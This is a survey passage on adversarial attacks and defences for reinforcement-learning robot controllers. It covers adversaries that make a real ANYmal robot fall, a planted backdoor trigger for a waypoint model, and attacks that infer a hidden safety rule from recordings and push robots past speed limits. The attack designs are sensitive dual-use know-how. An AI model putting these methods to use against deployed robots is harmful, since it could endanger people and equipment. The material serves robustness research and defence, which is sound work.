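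α also sets the trade-off between normal and worst-case performance. When attacks reach the permitted limit, the best response switches to a safer action only if that action gains more than α/(1 − α) units of worst-case reward for each unit of normal reward it gives up. At α = 0.6, the action must gain more than 1.5 units.

The researchers tested this by fine-tuning a SAC controller for HalfCheetah for 30 million steps. They capped the attack strength, measured as the combined size of the errors, at 0.3, but occasionally used stronger attacks of up to 0.5. Controllers trained with α between 0.3 and 0.7 performed well across a wide range of attack strengths, and 0.6 gave the best results. Controllers trained at one fixed strength resisted attacks of about that strength but did worse against much weaker or stronger ones. Training at random strengths helped, but the reward-preserving version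 did better both with and without an attack.

This evidence is promising but limited. It comes from one simulated robot, HalfCheetah, with three training runs per setting, and the main tests used the same one-step gradient attack as the training. HalfCheetah is also an easier test than Hopper because its episodes don't end when it tips over, so strong attacks don't cut its training episodes short. The main comparison covers fixed and random attack strengths but not ATLA, WocaR or GRAD. The newest of these defences is therefore a good way to choose an attack budget, but it hasn't yet been tested against an adversary that plans over the whole episode.

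### Defences that only look strong

The return under attack depends on the attack as much as on the controller. The Walker2d controller trained using SA-PPO with SGLD kept 97% of its normal return under MAD, but 50% under Robust Sarsa and MAD combined. MAD was a particularly poor test because it maximises the quantity that SA-PPO's penalty reduces, so a high return under MAD mainly shows that training reduced that quantity.

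The details of an attack also affect how much harm it does. When Robust Sarsa attacked the Hopper controller trained with the convex version of SA-PPO, the return was 1,236 with the term that keeps the attack's critic steady and 3,015 without it. On the ordinary Humanoid controller, however, the attack did more harm without the term. Because no single attack is always the strongest, *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Adversarial Perturbations on State Observations* reports the lowest return over several attacks.

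Returns from different papers are a poor basis for comparing defences, because the papers test against different attacks. SA-PPO kept a return of 6,074 on Humanoid in the 2020 tests, under attacks that choose each error without planning ahead. GRAD kept 2,736 in the 2023 tests, against an adversary trained on whole episodes to attack that particular controller. Liang and colleagues warn that penalties like SA-PPO's may not reliably improve worst-case performance in continuous control. Stronger attacks have kept appearing, such as DAPGD in 2025 and AAT in 2026, so a return measured under older attacks is best read as an upper limit on what the controller would keep under newer ones.

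### What can be guaranteed

A certified defence replaces the search for attacks with a proof that no attack within the budget can have more than a stated effect. Interval bounds and convex relaxation can supply such proofs. For a controller that chooses from a list of actions, the proof can show that the choice never changes. In the 2020 paper, a controller for the Atari game Pong had such a proof for every frame of the test episodes, with each pixel allowed to change by one step on the 0-to-255 scale. Because no action could change, the proof also guaranteed the score for those episodes.

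If some frames lack a proof, someone would have to check every combination of the actions possible in them. With 50 such frames and two possible actions in each, that is 2⁵⁰ combinations, or about a million billion. But a missing proof doesn't mean that an attack exists. In the game Road Runner, only 47.5% of the actions had a proof, yet a 50-step PGD attack left the average score practically unchanged.

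An attack almost always changes a continuous action at least a little, so the proof can only limit the size of the change. Torques in these tasks run from −1 to 1, so a guaranteed range of width 2 rules nothing out. Ordinary DDPG controllers usually had ranges close to that width at the budgets used in the attacks, which ran from 0.05 for Walker2d to 1.5 for Reacher, a simulated two-jointed arm. The penalty made the ranges a few times narrower.

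Even a narrow range for the torque doesn't limit the loss of reward, because the robot's body can amplify small errors. If a balancing robot's deviation grows by 5% at each step, it becomes about 130 times as large after 100 steps. Proving a limit on the loss of reward would require tracking the robot through every state that the permitted torques could lead to, including states where nobody has checked the controller. The researchers consider this feasible only for very simple systems, such as a pole balanced on a cart.

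A Lipschitz limit is another way to bound the action. A network has Lipschitz constant L if its output changes by at most L times the change in its input. An attacker who can change each of Walker2d's 17 measurements by 0.05 can move the observation by at most 0.05 × √17, or about 0.21. Guaranteeing that the action stays within 0.1 of its normal value therefore requires an L of no more than about 0.49. This guarantee would hold for every observation, not just those seen in training. But the limit also applies to real changes, so the controller could not respond strongly to a small stumble. A common way to calculate L is to multiply together the maximum stretch of each layer, but this gives a very loose upper bound. For three layers that each stretch distances by at most 3, the bound is 27, which would allow the action to change by more than its whole range.

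Randomized smoothing works with any network. The controller adds fresh Gaussian noise to its observation many times and averages the resulting actions. A false reading shifts the distribution of noisy inputs, but the new distribution largely overlaps the original, so the average action can't change much. For an action between −1 and 1, noise with a standard deviation of 0.5 and the same attack on Walker2d, the action can move by at most about 0.33. However, the controller must work with noise ten times as large as the attack.

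Smoothing can also give a guarantee for the total reward, as Kumar, Levine and Feizi showed in 2022. The controller adds noise once per step, and tests establish the probability p that its return reaches some target. If B is the combined size of all the attacker's errors over the whole episode and σ is the standard deviation of the noise, the probability under attack is at least

Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − B/σ)

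where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. Suppose that a noisy Walker2d controller reaches its target in 99% of episodes. If B equals σ, the guarantee is 91%, and if B is three times σ, it is only 25%.

The proof needs no model of the robot's body, but the budget B has to cover the entire episode. With σ = 0.2, an attacker who changes all 17 measurements by 0.05 reaches a B of about 0.21 in one step, so the 91% guarantee covers roughly one step at full strength. Over 1,000 steps, the same attacker reaches a B of 6.5, about 33 times σ, and the guaranteed probability is practically zero. The guarantee would last the whole episode only if the errors stayed below about 0.0015 per measurement, a thirtieth of the size used in the Robust Sarsa attack.

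## Making a real four-legged robot fall

The attacks on walking robots described so far took place in simulators. In *Rethinking Robustness Assessment*, Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2024) attacked a physical robot, the four-legged ANYmal. They chose a controller trained for rough terrain, from *Learning robust perceptive locomotion for quadrupedal robots in the wild* (Miki, Lee and colleagues, 2022). That controller had driven four ANYmals in the Subterranean Challenge, a competition that the US defence research agency DARPA held in tunnels, caves and underground urban spaces. The robots explored more than 1,700 metres without a fall, and their team won.

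### Inputs, outputs and training

The controller reads 341 numbers fifty times a second. Three are the velocity command, which sets the target forward speed, sideways speed and turning rate and comes from an operator or navigation program. Another 208 are ground heights around the feet, taken from a map that the robot builds with laser scanners or depth cameras. Most of the others describe the robot's body, including its velocity, the positions and speeds of its 12 joints, and the direction of gravity relative to its body, which shows how far it is tilting. The network also has a memory, so earlier readings affect its output.

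Each leg has a built-in stepping motion. Of the controller's 16 outputs, four adjust the timing of the legs and 12 adjust the target positions of the joints.

Miki and colleagues trained the controller in simulation with domain randomization, varying the body and leg masses and the starting posture in each episode. The simulator also pushed and twisted the body, and sometimes made the feet slippery. They used PPO to train a teacher network that received exact data on the terrain and the disturbances. They then trained a second network, the one used on the robot, to imitate the teacher from the kind of readings a real robot has. Its terrain heights contained errors in every episode, and in 10% of episodes the errors were so large that the map was useless. The real robot could climb stairs with its sensors covered. The main text describes no comparable noise on the robot's estimate of its own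 tilt.

### What the adversary may change

Shi and colleagues trained an adversary that receives the same inputs as the controller and updates its attack every 0.02 seconds. It can act through three channels.

| Channel | Limit | Largest change in 0.02 s |
|---|---|---|
| Velocity command | 0.5 m/s in any direction, 0.5 rad/s turning | 0.05 m/s, 0.05 rad/s |
| Orientation estimate | 3° of error in roll, pitch and yaw | 0.3° |
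| Force on the feet | 15 N | 1.5 N |

Only the orientation error is an observation attack in the usual sense, because it leaves the robot's true tilt unchanged. A false command gives the robot a different task, and a force changes its physical state directly. The researchers wanted to cover everything that might plausibly go wrong in the field. They left out errors in joint readings because modern joint sensors are very accurate.

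All three limits are mild. The robot can walk at 1.2 m/s and turn at 3 rad/s, so it could easily follow any of these commands under normal conditions. A force of 15 N is about the weight of 1.5 kg, and the robot weighs about 50 kg. An attack needs at least 0.2 seconds to go from zero to its limit and at least 0.4 seconds to go from one extreme to the other.

The adversary learns by running the controller in simulation and observing the results. This is a black-box attack because it doesn't use the controller's parameters, but the attacker still needs a copy of the controller to train the adversary.

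### A reward for falls

The adversary is trained with PPO to maximise

expected value of Σ γᵗ · (−1 + bₜ) − λ · ‖θ₁‖ · ‖θ₂‖ · … · ‖θₙ‖

where the sum runs until the robot fails. The −1 is a penalty for every step on which the robot stays up, so a quick fall scores better than a slow one. The term bₜ is a bonus for tilting the body, shaking it, or pushing the joint torques past their limits. The robot almost never falls early in the adversary's training, so without a bonus nearly every attempt would score the same. The bonus gives credit for coming close.

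Shi and colleagues got no falls when they rewarded the adversary with the negative of the controller's own reward, as many attacks on simulated walkers do. The standard simulated walkers earn a bonus for every step they stay upright, so a fall loses them a lot of reward. This robot's reward also includes penalties for things like high torque and poor foot clearance, and a fall yields zero. In an invented example where bad walking earns −0.5 per step, a robot that staggers for 500 steps ends with −250, while one that falls after 50 steps ends with −25. An adversary that minimises this reward therefore does better by keeping the robot staggering than by making it fall.

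The adversary also could not make the robot fall without the penalty for each step the robot stayed upright. It still succeeded without the bonuses for tilting and shaking, but training took 650 iterations instead of 240. Without the torque bonus, training took 720 iterations.

The last term in the objective is the Lipschitz penalty. Without it, the adversary learned to jump between extremes, such as +3° and −3°, whereas real orientation errors drift more slowly. The robot's readings usually change little in 0.02 seconds, so an adversary network with a small Lipschitz constant also changes its attack little in that time. In the penalty, ‖θᵢ‖ is the most that layer i of the adversary's network can magnify the largest change in its inputs. The product of these values over all layers is the same loose upper limit on the Lipschitz constant as before, but a loose limit is enough for a penalty,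 which only has to push training toward a smaller constant.

### Three degrees of error

The adversary made the simulated robot fall on flat ground using false commands and orientation errors of up to 3°. Shi and colleagues then ran the same attack on the real ANYmal, leaving out the forces because they could not reproduce them accurately. The real robot also lost its balance, and the researchers caught it just before it fell to prevent damage. When they scaled the orientation errors down to 2°, the robot stayed up in simulation and in reality.

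The paper does not report the number of hardware runs, so the success rate is unknown. The results in simulation and on the real robot matched at both levels, so the weakness is probably not a quirk of the simulator. The attack's failure at 2° is limited reassurance, because the researchers only scaled down an attack trained with a 3° limit. An adversary trained from the start with a 2° limit might have found a different sequence that worked.

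Errors of this size occur. On a flat indoor floor, the robot's orientation estimate differed from motion-capture measurements by up to almost 3°, and the errors tend to grow on uneven or slippery ground. Shi and colleagues conclude that the risk of such a failure in normal operation is "non-negligible". But a natural accident would happen only if the errors followed a harmful sequence while the commands changed at the wrong moments. The 1,700 metres without a fall suggest this is rare.

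A deliberate attacker doesn't have to wait for harmful inputs to occur by chance, but does need a way to alter the inputs. One way is to break into the robot's software. *Program-Level Adversarial Co-Adaptive Self-Play for Robotic Security* (Benaharon, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) cites a vulnerability in another four-legged robot, the Unitree Go2, that let an attacker on a nearby network install code. Interfering with the motion sensors from outside looks harder. *SoK* (2025), a review of humanoid robot security, describes an experiment in which sound at the right frequency destabilised drones by disturbing their gyroscopes. The review only infers that humanoids could suffer similar errors, and steering those errors through a precise sequence would be harder than causing them.

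None of the three channels was enough alone, but any two together made the robot fall. One possible reason is that the controller can handle an awkward command if its tilt reading is correct, and can handle a wrong tilt reading if the robot isn't changing direction. The result depends on the limits, since a large enough force alone would make the robot fall.

Shi and colleagues didn't test whether attackers can exploit particular phases of the robot's stride, although *Cybersecurity of Teleoperated Quadruped Robots* (2026), a survey, credits their work with showing this. In simulation, they found that an adversary with access to the terrain heights could use stairs to make the robot fall, first turning it into a vulnerable position at the edge and then tipping it over. They ran the hardware tests on flat ground for safety, so those tests probably don't show the worst case.

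The weakness isn't unique to neural networks either. With the same limits on commands and orientation, an adversary also defeated a conventional controller that uses an explicit physical model to plan the simulated Unitree A1's movements.

### Random pushes and human attackers

To find out whether simpler tests would have revealed such weaknesses, Shi and colleagues used a more basic controller that has no memory or terrain map and was trained without random pushes. They told the simulated robot to walk forward at 0.4 m/s on flat ground and allowed pushes of up to 100 N on its body along each horizontal axis.

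The four standard tests were a constant random push, random pushes that changed every two seconds, maximum-strength pushes in random directions that also changed every two seconds, and a single push lasting 0.2 seconds. None caused a fall in 1,000 trials, while the learned adversary made the robot fall every time. With no falls in 1,000 independent trials, the rate of falls under such random pushes is probably below 0.3%, but this result is almost no evidence about pushes that someone has chosen deliberately.

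The adversary could change its pushes much faster than the standard tests did, which may account for some of the gap. A competition with human attackers allowed a fairer comparison in this respect. Shi and colleagues gave 100 volunteers with a background in robotics five minutes each to make the robot fall, using joysticks to push it and to override its sideways and turning commands. Three succeeded, with attacks that took an average of 4.0, 5.8 and 11.5 seconds respectively. A learned adversary limited to five changes per second, and without access to the joint readings, took 1.38 seconds, although it had trained against the controller beforehand while the volunteers had only their five minutes.

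The researchers trained another controller with random forces of up to 100 N that changed five times a second. It withstood larger pushes than a controller trained without random forces, but a learned adversary limited to 100 N still made the robot fall.

A rough calculation shows why random training can miss such attacks. Suppose that a fall requires seven pushes in a row, each within the correct eighth of the possible directions. Random pushes would produce that sequence about once in 8⁷ attempts, or once in two million. The adversary sees how the robot responds and can choose each push based on that response.

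### Fine-tuning against the adversary

To build a defence, Shi and colleagues trained an adversary that could use all three channels against the competition controller. They then continued training the controller in simulation, with a 5% chance of facing the adversary instead of the usual random disturbances. They kept the share low because an adversary that makes the robot fall too often also makes it overcautious. In the 2020 tests on simulated walkers, controllers attacked on half of their training steps never learned to walk properly. This controller, by contrast, could already walk and still trained mostly under ordinary conditions.

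The researchers then trained new adversaries against the improved controller. These failed at every orientation limit tested, from 0.1° to 5°, both in simulation and on the real robot, even when the operator further disturbed the real robot. The improved controller also kept its balance better on a wet whiteboard and a soft mattress, where the original quickly lost it.

One round of fine-tuning had little effect on the robot's normal performance. Across flat ground, rough ground, stairs and random stones, the average joint torque changed by between −1.76 and +0.42 newton-metres, and the error in following the commanded speed changed by at most 0.008 m/s. Alternating training made the battery controller worse in normal use, but fine-tuning doesn't seem to have done the same to the robot's controller.

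### What a failed re-attack proves

The new adversaries used a method that had defeated the original controller, so their failure is good evidence that fine-tuning removed the weaknesses this method can find. A successful attack within 5° may still exist. Shi and colleagues acknowledge that they can't guarantee finding every weakness, and each training run tends to settle on a single strategy.

The paper's experiments with the reward show that a failed attack can be misleading. The adversary that used the negative of the controller's reward never caused a fall, although the robot was vulnerable, so anyone who had tried only that adversary would have called the controller robust. The adversary without the torque bonus needed 720 iterations, so a researcher who stopped at 500 might have reached the same wrong conclusion.

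Fine-tuning may also repair only the weakness that the last adversary exploited. In one test on the basic controller, Shi and colleagues deliberately left sideways pushes out of the original training. The first adversary made the robot fall by pushing it to the left. Fine-tuning fixed this, but a second adversary then exploited the robot's remaining vulnerability to pushes to the right. After another round of fine-tuning, the robot resisted pushes in both directions much better. Attacking the robot again can reveal a remaining weakness, as it did here, but cannot show that none are left.

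*Coverage Aware Active Evaluation for Failure Discovery with Paired Systems* (2026) reports a similar problem in a much smaller search. The researchers described each scenario for a four-legged robot with only three numbers, whereas an adversary that chooses a new attack 50 times a second has far more possibilities to explore. They found two symmetric groups of failures, much like the left and right pushes. An existing search method concentrated on borderline failures and often missed the severe ones.

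The re-attacks also omitted some inputs, including the 208 terrain heights. Shi and colleagues expect these to be vulnerable too, but doubt that their method is the best way to search so many inputs at once. A more informative test would keep raising the limits until a new adversary succeeded, and report that threshold. The researchers did something similar with pushing forces on simpler controllers, but for the competition controller we know only that their adversaries needed more than 5°.

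Attackers who can study the defence may switch to another input. Benaharon and colleagues had AI coding agents write attack and defence programs for a simulated Unitree G1, a humanoid robot, over eight rounds. The defence left the walking controller unchanged and checked the controller's inputs for signs of tampering. One attack made the robot fall by gradually raising a false tilt reading, so that the early values passed the check. When the defending agent lowered the largest acceptable tilt from 0.35 to 0.22 radians (20° to 13°), the robot completed its walk in two of three runs. The attacking agents then turned to other inputs, and later added a slow drift in the rotation readings that stayed below the alarm level. Over the whole contest, the defended robot finished only 11 of 90 walks against attacks that could stop an undefended one. These attacks were much cruder than 3° errors, and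 retraining the controller might have worked better than filtering its inputs.

### Later attacks on legged and humanoid robots

Several later attacks concentrate on the inputs or moments that matter most. In *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning in Robotics via Adaptive Gradient-Masked Adversarial Attacks* (2025), an attack on selected inputs made a walking robot fall, while a standard gradient attack with the same budget of 0.125 only made it slightly unsteady. Zhang, Duan and colleagues (2025), in *State-Aware Perturbation Optimization for Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning*, show a similar effect on a simulated four-wheeled robot. Errors spread evenly over all its readings barely changed its route, but concentrating the same error budget in the forward direction led it into hazards and kept it from reaching its goal. If the budget limits the combined size of the errors, leaving unimportant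 readings alone allows larger errors in the important ones.

Zhang, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Robust Motion Skills via Critical Adversarial Attacks for Humanoid Robots*, instead attack only at selected moments. Their adversary for the Unitree G1 alters both the robot's readings and its actions, and it receives a fixed penalty λ for each step on which it attacks. It also uses Shi's Lipschitz penalty. In one simulated example, the adversary did nothing while the robot walked on flat ground, then made a few changes as the robot reached some stairs, and the robot fell.

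The researchers trained the controller and this adversary in turns. The table gives success rates in simulation.

| Training | Random disturbances | Learned attack |
|---|---|---|
| No disturbances | 77.3% | 0% |
| Domain randomization | 94.4% | 0% |
| Training against the adversary | 97.4% | 95.7% |

The random disturbances and the learned attack acted on the same quantities within the same limits, so the middle row supports Shi's finding that random training is not enough. The 95.7% is harder to interpret, because the controller had trained against this kind of adversary and a different one might attack more effectively. An adversary that attacked all the time was stronger, but training against it made the robot perform worse in undisturbed conditions than domain randomization did. Shi and colleagues tried to avoid this overcaution with their 5% share.

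The same researchers tested the real G1 on difficult terrain rather than under attack. In 20 attempts on each surface, the controller trained against the adversary succeeded 90% of the time on slopes and 85% on stairs, compared with 55% and 45% for the one trained with domain randomization. Adversarial training therefore seems useful even to engineers who don't expect an attacker.

Domain randomization has become standard for humanoids. According to *FADA* (2026), which proposes a way to adapt controllers to a particular robot, very broad randomization often makes controllers too conservative. Randomization also covers only the quantities that someone thought to vary. *Sim-to-Real of Humanoid Locomotion Policies via Joint Torque Space Perturbation Injection* (2026) instead uses neural networks during training to disturb the joint torques in ways that depend on the robot's state. This prepared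 controllers for flexible joints, whose effects the usual randomization of masses and similar properties cannot imitate, and the method worked on TOCABI, a real humanoid.

An attacker can also target the program that sets the robot's route and leave the walking controller alone. *StepTrigger* (2026) plants a backdoor, a hidden response to a chosen signal, in a model that picks a simulated robot's next waypoint from camera images. The signal is a pattern of foot contacts, which a patch of specially shaped ground is meant to produce. It makes the robot head towards an object that stands in for a person. The researchers plan to test whether such patches work on a real Unitree Go1.

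## Attacking a mobile robot trained to obey safety limits

Engineers often want a robot to work quickly without breaking certain rules, such as a speed limit. Safe reinforcement learning treats these as separate aims. The controller earns a reward for the work and incurs a cost for breaking a rule, typically 1 for each time step in which it does so. Training looks for the controller that

maximises the expected value of Σ γᵗ · rₜ while keeping the expected value of Σ γᵗ · cₜ at or below κ

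where κ is the permitted cost. A common method, PPO-Lagrangian, uses PPO to maximise the reward minus λ times the cost. It raises the weight λ while the cost is above κ and lowers it when the cost is below. Training normally measures the cost with true observations, so a controller that meets the limit in training may still exceed it when its readings are false.

### When breaking the rule pays

In *On the Robustness of Safe Reinforcement Learning under Observational Perturbations*, Liu, Guo and colleagues (2022) point out that a limit matters only if breaking it would earn more reward. They prove that the best permitted controller then has an expected cost of exactly κ, the maximum allowed. (The proof lets the controller carry an extra two-way switch.) Such a controller has no margin, and an attack that increases its reward must also push it over the limit.

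The max-reward attack looks for the false reading with the highest estimated reward, whereas most attacks try to lower the reward. The max-cost attack looks for the reading with the highest estimated cost. Both use the controller's parameters and a critic. In one task, a simulated car earns reward for driving fast along a corridor and incurs a cost if it leaves the corridor or exceeds a speed limit. With ε = 0.05, the max-reward attack raised the car's average cost per episode from 0.16 to 184 and its reward from 561 to 625, so an operator who monitored only the reward would have thought the car was doing better. The max-cost attack had almost the same effect.

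MAD, the attack that changes the action as much as possible, lowered rewards but barely raised costs. A car that drives badly may also drive slowly, which keeps it within the limit.

Liu and colleagues also bound the extra cost that one false reading can cause in state s:

extra cost ≤ 2Lε · [pₛ · C + γC/(1 − γ)]

Here L limits how fast the controller's action distribution changes with its input, C is the largest cost per step, and pₛ is the highest probability that a single action leads straight to a violation. They take pₛ as a reason to keep well away from unsafe states. This is sensible advice, but the bound hardly supports it, because with γ = 0.99 and C = 1, the second term in the brackets is 99, while pₛ adds at most 1.

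### Working out the rule from recordings

*Demonstration-Guided Observation Attacks on Black-Box Safe Reinforcement Learning Controllers for Robotic Systems*, the 2026 robot study, examines what an attacker can do without access to the controller's parameters or critics. The attacker has recordings of 20 episodes in which the controller works normally. The attacker can't test inputs on the controller beforehand, but can alter the readings it receives while it is running. The recordings don't include the safety rule, so the attacker has to infer it.

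The attacker infers the hidden rule through inverse constrained reinforcement learning. The attacker trains a second controller on the same task reward and compares the states it reaches with those in the recordings. If the second controller drives at 2 metres per second because speed earns reward, but the recorded one never exceeds 1.5, something other than the reward must be limiting the recorded one's speed. The attacker trains a network ĉ to give high scores to states that the second controller visits and the recorded one avoids, then trains the second controller to avoid those states, and repeats the process. In the end, ĉ approximates the hidden rule, and the second controller, π̂, imitates the real one.

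A third network, f̂, is a dynamics model like the one in Weng and colleagues' attack on simulated walkers, trained here on the recordings. The attacker links the three networks:

choose δ within the budget to maximise ĉ(f̂(o, π̂(o + δ)))

The score ĉ measures how much the predicted observation looks like a violation. It replaces the target state that Weng's attacker had to choose. The attacker follows the gradient through all three networks for 25 PGD steps of 0.05ε each, then sends the result to the real controller. In the speeding example, the attack might lower the speed reading so that the controller accelerates.

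The imitator attack on the battery also used recordings, but its attacker already knew that reversing a command would do harm. Here the recordings also help the attacker work out what would do harm. To train the second controller, the attacker still needs the task reward and somewhere to practise, such as a simulator.

### Simulated cars and drones

The researchers tested the attack on cars and drones in four tasks, and on a car in the MetaDrive driving simulator. The "Run" tasks limit speed and penalise leaving a corridor. In the "Circle" tasks, the robot earns reward for following a circle that extends beyond the permitted area. MetaDrive has a speed limit of 10 km/h. The table gives the average cost per episode, which is the number of time steps in which the robot breaks a safety limit. Episodes last up to 300 steps, or 1,001 in MetaDrive.

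| Task | Range of ε | No attack | Smallest ε | Largest ε |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CarCircle | 0.05–0.20 | 1.14 | 80.60 | 124.80 |
| CarRun | 0.05–0.20 | 0.10 | 1.88 | 256.62 |
| DroneRun | 0.05–0.20 | 0.00 | 8.68 | 256.14 |
| DroneCircle | 0.01–0.05 | 0.16 | 27.18 | 54.82 |
| MetaDrive | 0.003–0.007 | 0.01 | 7.73 | 11.93 |

The reward was often a poor indicator of an attack. In MetaDrive, it was 256.5 without an attack and between 246.7 and 255.8 under attack. In DroneRun, it fell from 1,137 without an attack to 829 at the smallest attack budget, but only to 964 at the largest.

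The total cost can also be misleading. On DroneCircle, raising ε from 0.01 to 0.20 increased the share of episodes that ended early from 4% to 94%. The cost per step nearly tripled, but the total cost fell at the larger values of ε because fewer steps remained in which to break the rule.

The attack did more harm than random errors in 12 of the 15 combinations of task and budget. In seven of those, it also did more harm than both the max-cost and max-reward attacks, which used the controller's critics. The three exceptions were CarRun at the smallest budget and DroneRun at the two smaller budgets. On DroneRun at ε = 0.10, random errors caused an average cost of about 129, while the attack caused only 66. Using the real controller's gradient instead of the imitator's raised the cost to 267. The inferred rule was therefore good enough, and the weak point was probably the imitator.

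Another test supports the inferred rule. The researchers retrained ĉ after shuffling the labels identifying which controller each state came from. With the real controller's gradient, the shuffled versions caused only 22% to 71% of the original cost, depending on the task.

Across 11 pairs of separately trained controllers, the attack worked about as well with recordings of the other controller in the pair as with recordings of the one under attack (the median ratio of costs was 1.03). On CarRun, where the attack failed with the controllers' own recordings, recordings of other controllers raised the cost at ε = 0.10 from 4.9 to 102.4 for one controller and from 0 to 129.8 for another. Keeping a controller's recordings secret is therefore weak protection if recordings of other controllers exist for the same task. However, the attack looks less reliable in this test than in the main results,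 as it beat random errors in only 19 of 33 cases with the controllers' own recordings.

### A small robot on an indoor track

The physical trial used a ROSMASTER R2, a small wheeled robot with a camera. A fixed network compresses each camera image into 128 numbers. The controller takes these numbers, plus the robot's speed and turning rate, and outputs throttle and steering. The researchers trained the controller on the robot to keep the share of steps above 0.36 metres per second to at most 5%. Without an attack, the share was 4.2%.

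The attacker changed each of the 130 numbers by up to 0.1 and left the camera image unaltered. This requires access to the robot's software between the camera and the controller, and some of the altered numbers may not match any image the camera could take. Each test segment lasted 300 steps unless the robot left the track.

| Attack | Gradient from | Left the track | Average cost |
|---|---|---|---|
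| None | – | 0 of 20 | 9.0% |
| Random errors | – | 0 of 5 | 8.0% |
| MAD | Imitator | 6 of 15 | 30.8% |
| Squared change in action | Imitator | 4 of 10 | 34.7% |
| Inferred rule | Imitator | 17 of 19 | 65.2% |
| Squared change in action | Real controller | 5 of 5 | 83.9% |
| Inferred rule | Real controller | 5 of 5 | 81.9% |
| Cost critic | Real controller | 3 of 10 | 22.5% |

The inferred rule helped a great deal when the attacker had only the imitator, but it gave no advantage when the attacker had the real controller's gradient, because any large change in the action took the robot off the track. The cost critic was a poor guide because its estimates hardly varied within the budget, and following them mainly reduced the throttle.

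The cost percentages are an imperfect measure of how often the robot broke its safety limit, because they also count every step that it could not drive after leaving the track. Under the imitator-based attack with the inferred rule, the median segment lasted 93 of 300 steps, so the missing steps alone make up 69% of a segment. In training, leaving the track was penalized in the reward and did not count toward the cost. The cost also includes a limit on turning rate, which the researchers set afterwards from the robot's normal driving. The trial is good evidence that recordings can help an attacker make a real robot lose control, but weaker evidence that the attack made the robot break the speed limit it had learned.

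### Comparing the defences

*Demonstration-Guided Observation Attacks* also tests six defended controllers that Liu and colleagues released. Three used adversarial training, with random errors or one of the two critic-based attacks. The other three used the SA-PPO penalty on changes in the action, with false readings chosen by MAD, the max-cost attack or the max-reward attack. The first two columns of figures give the average cost under the demonstration-guided attack at ε = 0.10. The last two give the costs that Liu and colleagues measured under their max-cost attack, with ε = 0.05 for the car and 0.025 for the drone.

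| Training | CarCircle, from recordings | DroneRun, from recordings | CarCircle, max-cost | DroneRun, max-cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 96.8 | 65.6 | 38.6 | 79.0 |
| Random errors | 71.9 | 259.2 | 70.9 | 0.04 |
| Adversarial, max-cost | 65.1 | 108.2 | 1.4 | 3.0 |
| Adversarial, max-reward | 66.6 | 210.3 | 2.2 | 3.6 |
| Penalty, MAD | 56.1 | 28.6 | 126.3 | 52.4 |
| Penalty, max-cost | 0.8 | 0.0 | 91.1 | 23.0 |

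(The max-reward version of the penalty lowered the CarCircle cost to 31.3 in the newer test, but its drone barely moved in either study.)

The two studies rank the defences in opposite orders. The newer one concludes that the penalty reduces the attack's effect and that adversarial training is unreliable. The attacker's three networks fitted the defended controllers about as well as the undefended ones, so the penalty had not merely made the controller harder for the attacker to learn from. Giving the attack the real controller's gradient raised the best CarCircle result only from 0.8 to 7.5.

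But this controller may have a weakness that the newer attack doesn't expose. In the 2022 tests, five controllers of the same kind had an average cost of 91 at half the budget. The newer study tested only one, so luck may explain part of the difference. Running the max-cost attack on the released controller would help settle the question.

The newer attack defeated the adversarially trained controllers on CarCircle, but perhaps only outside the range they were trained for. Liu and colleagues trained with the same budgets they tested, so if the released controllers match those in their paper, the newer attack used twice the training budget on the car and four times on the drone. Adversarial training also may not be harmful on DroneRun, although the results in that column make it look so. The undefended drone's 65.6 comes from the case where the attack did worse than random errors, and the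 same drone reached 267 when the attack used its real gradient.

Caution may explain some of the penalty's success. The newer study reports that reward on DroneRun without an attack fell from 1,137 to 553, and a slower drone has more room below the speed limit. CarRun controllers trained with FOCOPS, another safe learning method, had no special defence but drove more slowly, earning about 7% to 15% less reward. They incurred no cost at attack budgets up to 0.10. Caution can't be the whole explanation on CarCircle, where controllers with the max-cost penalty kept 98% of the normal reward in the 2022 tests. For a limit learned from true observations, a margin below the limit therefore seems worth having in addition to a controller that reacts less to false readings. The margin is also easier for an engineer to check.

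The researchers then tried contaminating the recordings with noise or episodes of random behaviour before the attacker learned from them. On CarCircle, the attack caused 0.71 to 1.25 times its usual cost. On DroneCircle, it usually became much weaker, but legitimate imitators trained on the same recordings also got much worse, with their reward falling from 740 to at most 387. On DroneRun, contamination made the attack up to 25 times as harmful at the two smaller budgets. The original attack did less harm there than random errors, so almost any change to the recordings might have improved it. Contamination made the attacker's imitator and dynamics model much less accurate, but on CarCircle it made ĉ better at distinguishing safe states from unsafe ones, which may be because recordings of near-perfect driving show too little of what happens close to the limit.

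### Steering the controller towards another task

An attacker may want the controller to carry out a different task, regardless of the reward or the safety cost. This is the attacker's goal in *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning Against Adversarial Behavior Manipulation* (Yamabe, Fukuchi and Sakuma, 2024), where the recordings show that task instead of the controller's normal behaviour.

One network, D, learns to estimate the probability that a state and action came from the attacked controller and not from the recordings. A second network chooses the false readings and earns a reward of

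−log D(s, a)

This reward is close to zero when D easily recognises the attacked controller, and about 0.69 when D can't distinguish it and outputs a probability of one half. The attacker trains the second network by reinforcement learning, as with other learned adversaries, so they don't need the controller's parameters or, in one version, its actions. However, they must run the controller with many false readings during training, which the demonstration-guided attack avoids. *RAT* (Bai, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes an earlier attack that also induces chosen behaviours in simulated robots, but according to Yamabe and colleagues it needs the controller's parameters and usually thousands of labelled examples.

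Yamabe and colleagues tested their attack on simulated robot arms, trying to make each one do the opposite of its trained task. With ε = 0.3 on rescaled readings and 20 recorded episodes, the attack succeeded 58% of the time on average over ten tasks. A PGD attack that had the controller's parameters but chose each false reading separately succeeded 11% of the time. Results varied greatly by task: the attack always made an arm trained to open a drawer close it, but never made an arm trained to close a drawer open it. False readings can only trigger actions that the controller already produces for some nearby reading, and pulling a drawer open may need a sequence of actions that the second arm never learned.

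In another test, the researchers deliberately trained simulated walkers to earn only moderate rewards, to represent a vehicle whose designers had limited its speed. The attack raised the return of one walker, Hopper, from 1,405 to 3,198. As with the max-reward attack on the car, this would not count as harm under a defence that only prevents loss of reward.

Alternating training gave little protection against the arm attacks, presumably because its adversary had been trained to lower the reward rather than to impose a new task. When the attacker's goal was to close a window, for example, the strongest attack scored 4,505 on that task against an undefended controller, 4,270 after alternating training and 485 with the SA-PPO penalty. The penalty doesn't depend on the attacker's goal, which may also be why it worked better against the demonstration-guided attack.

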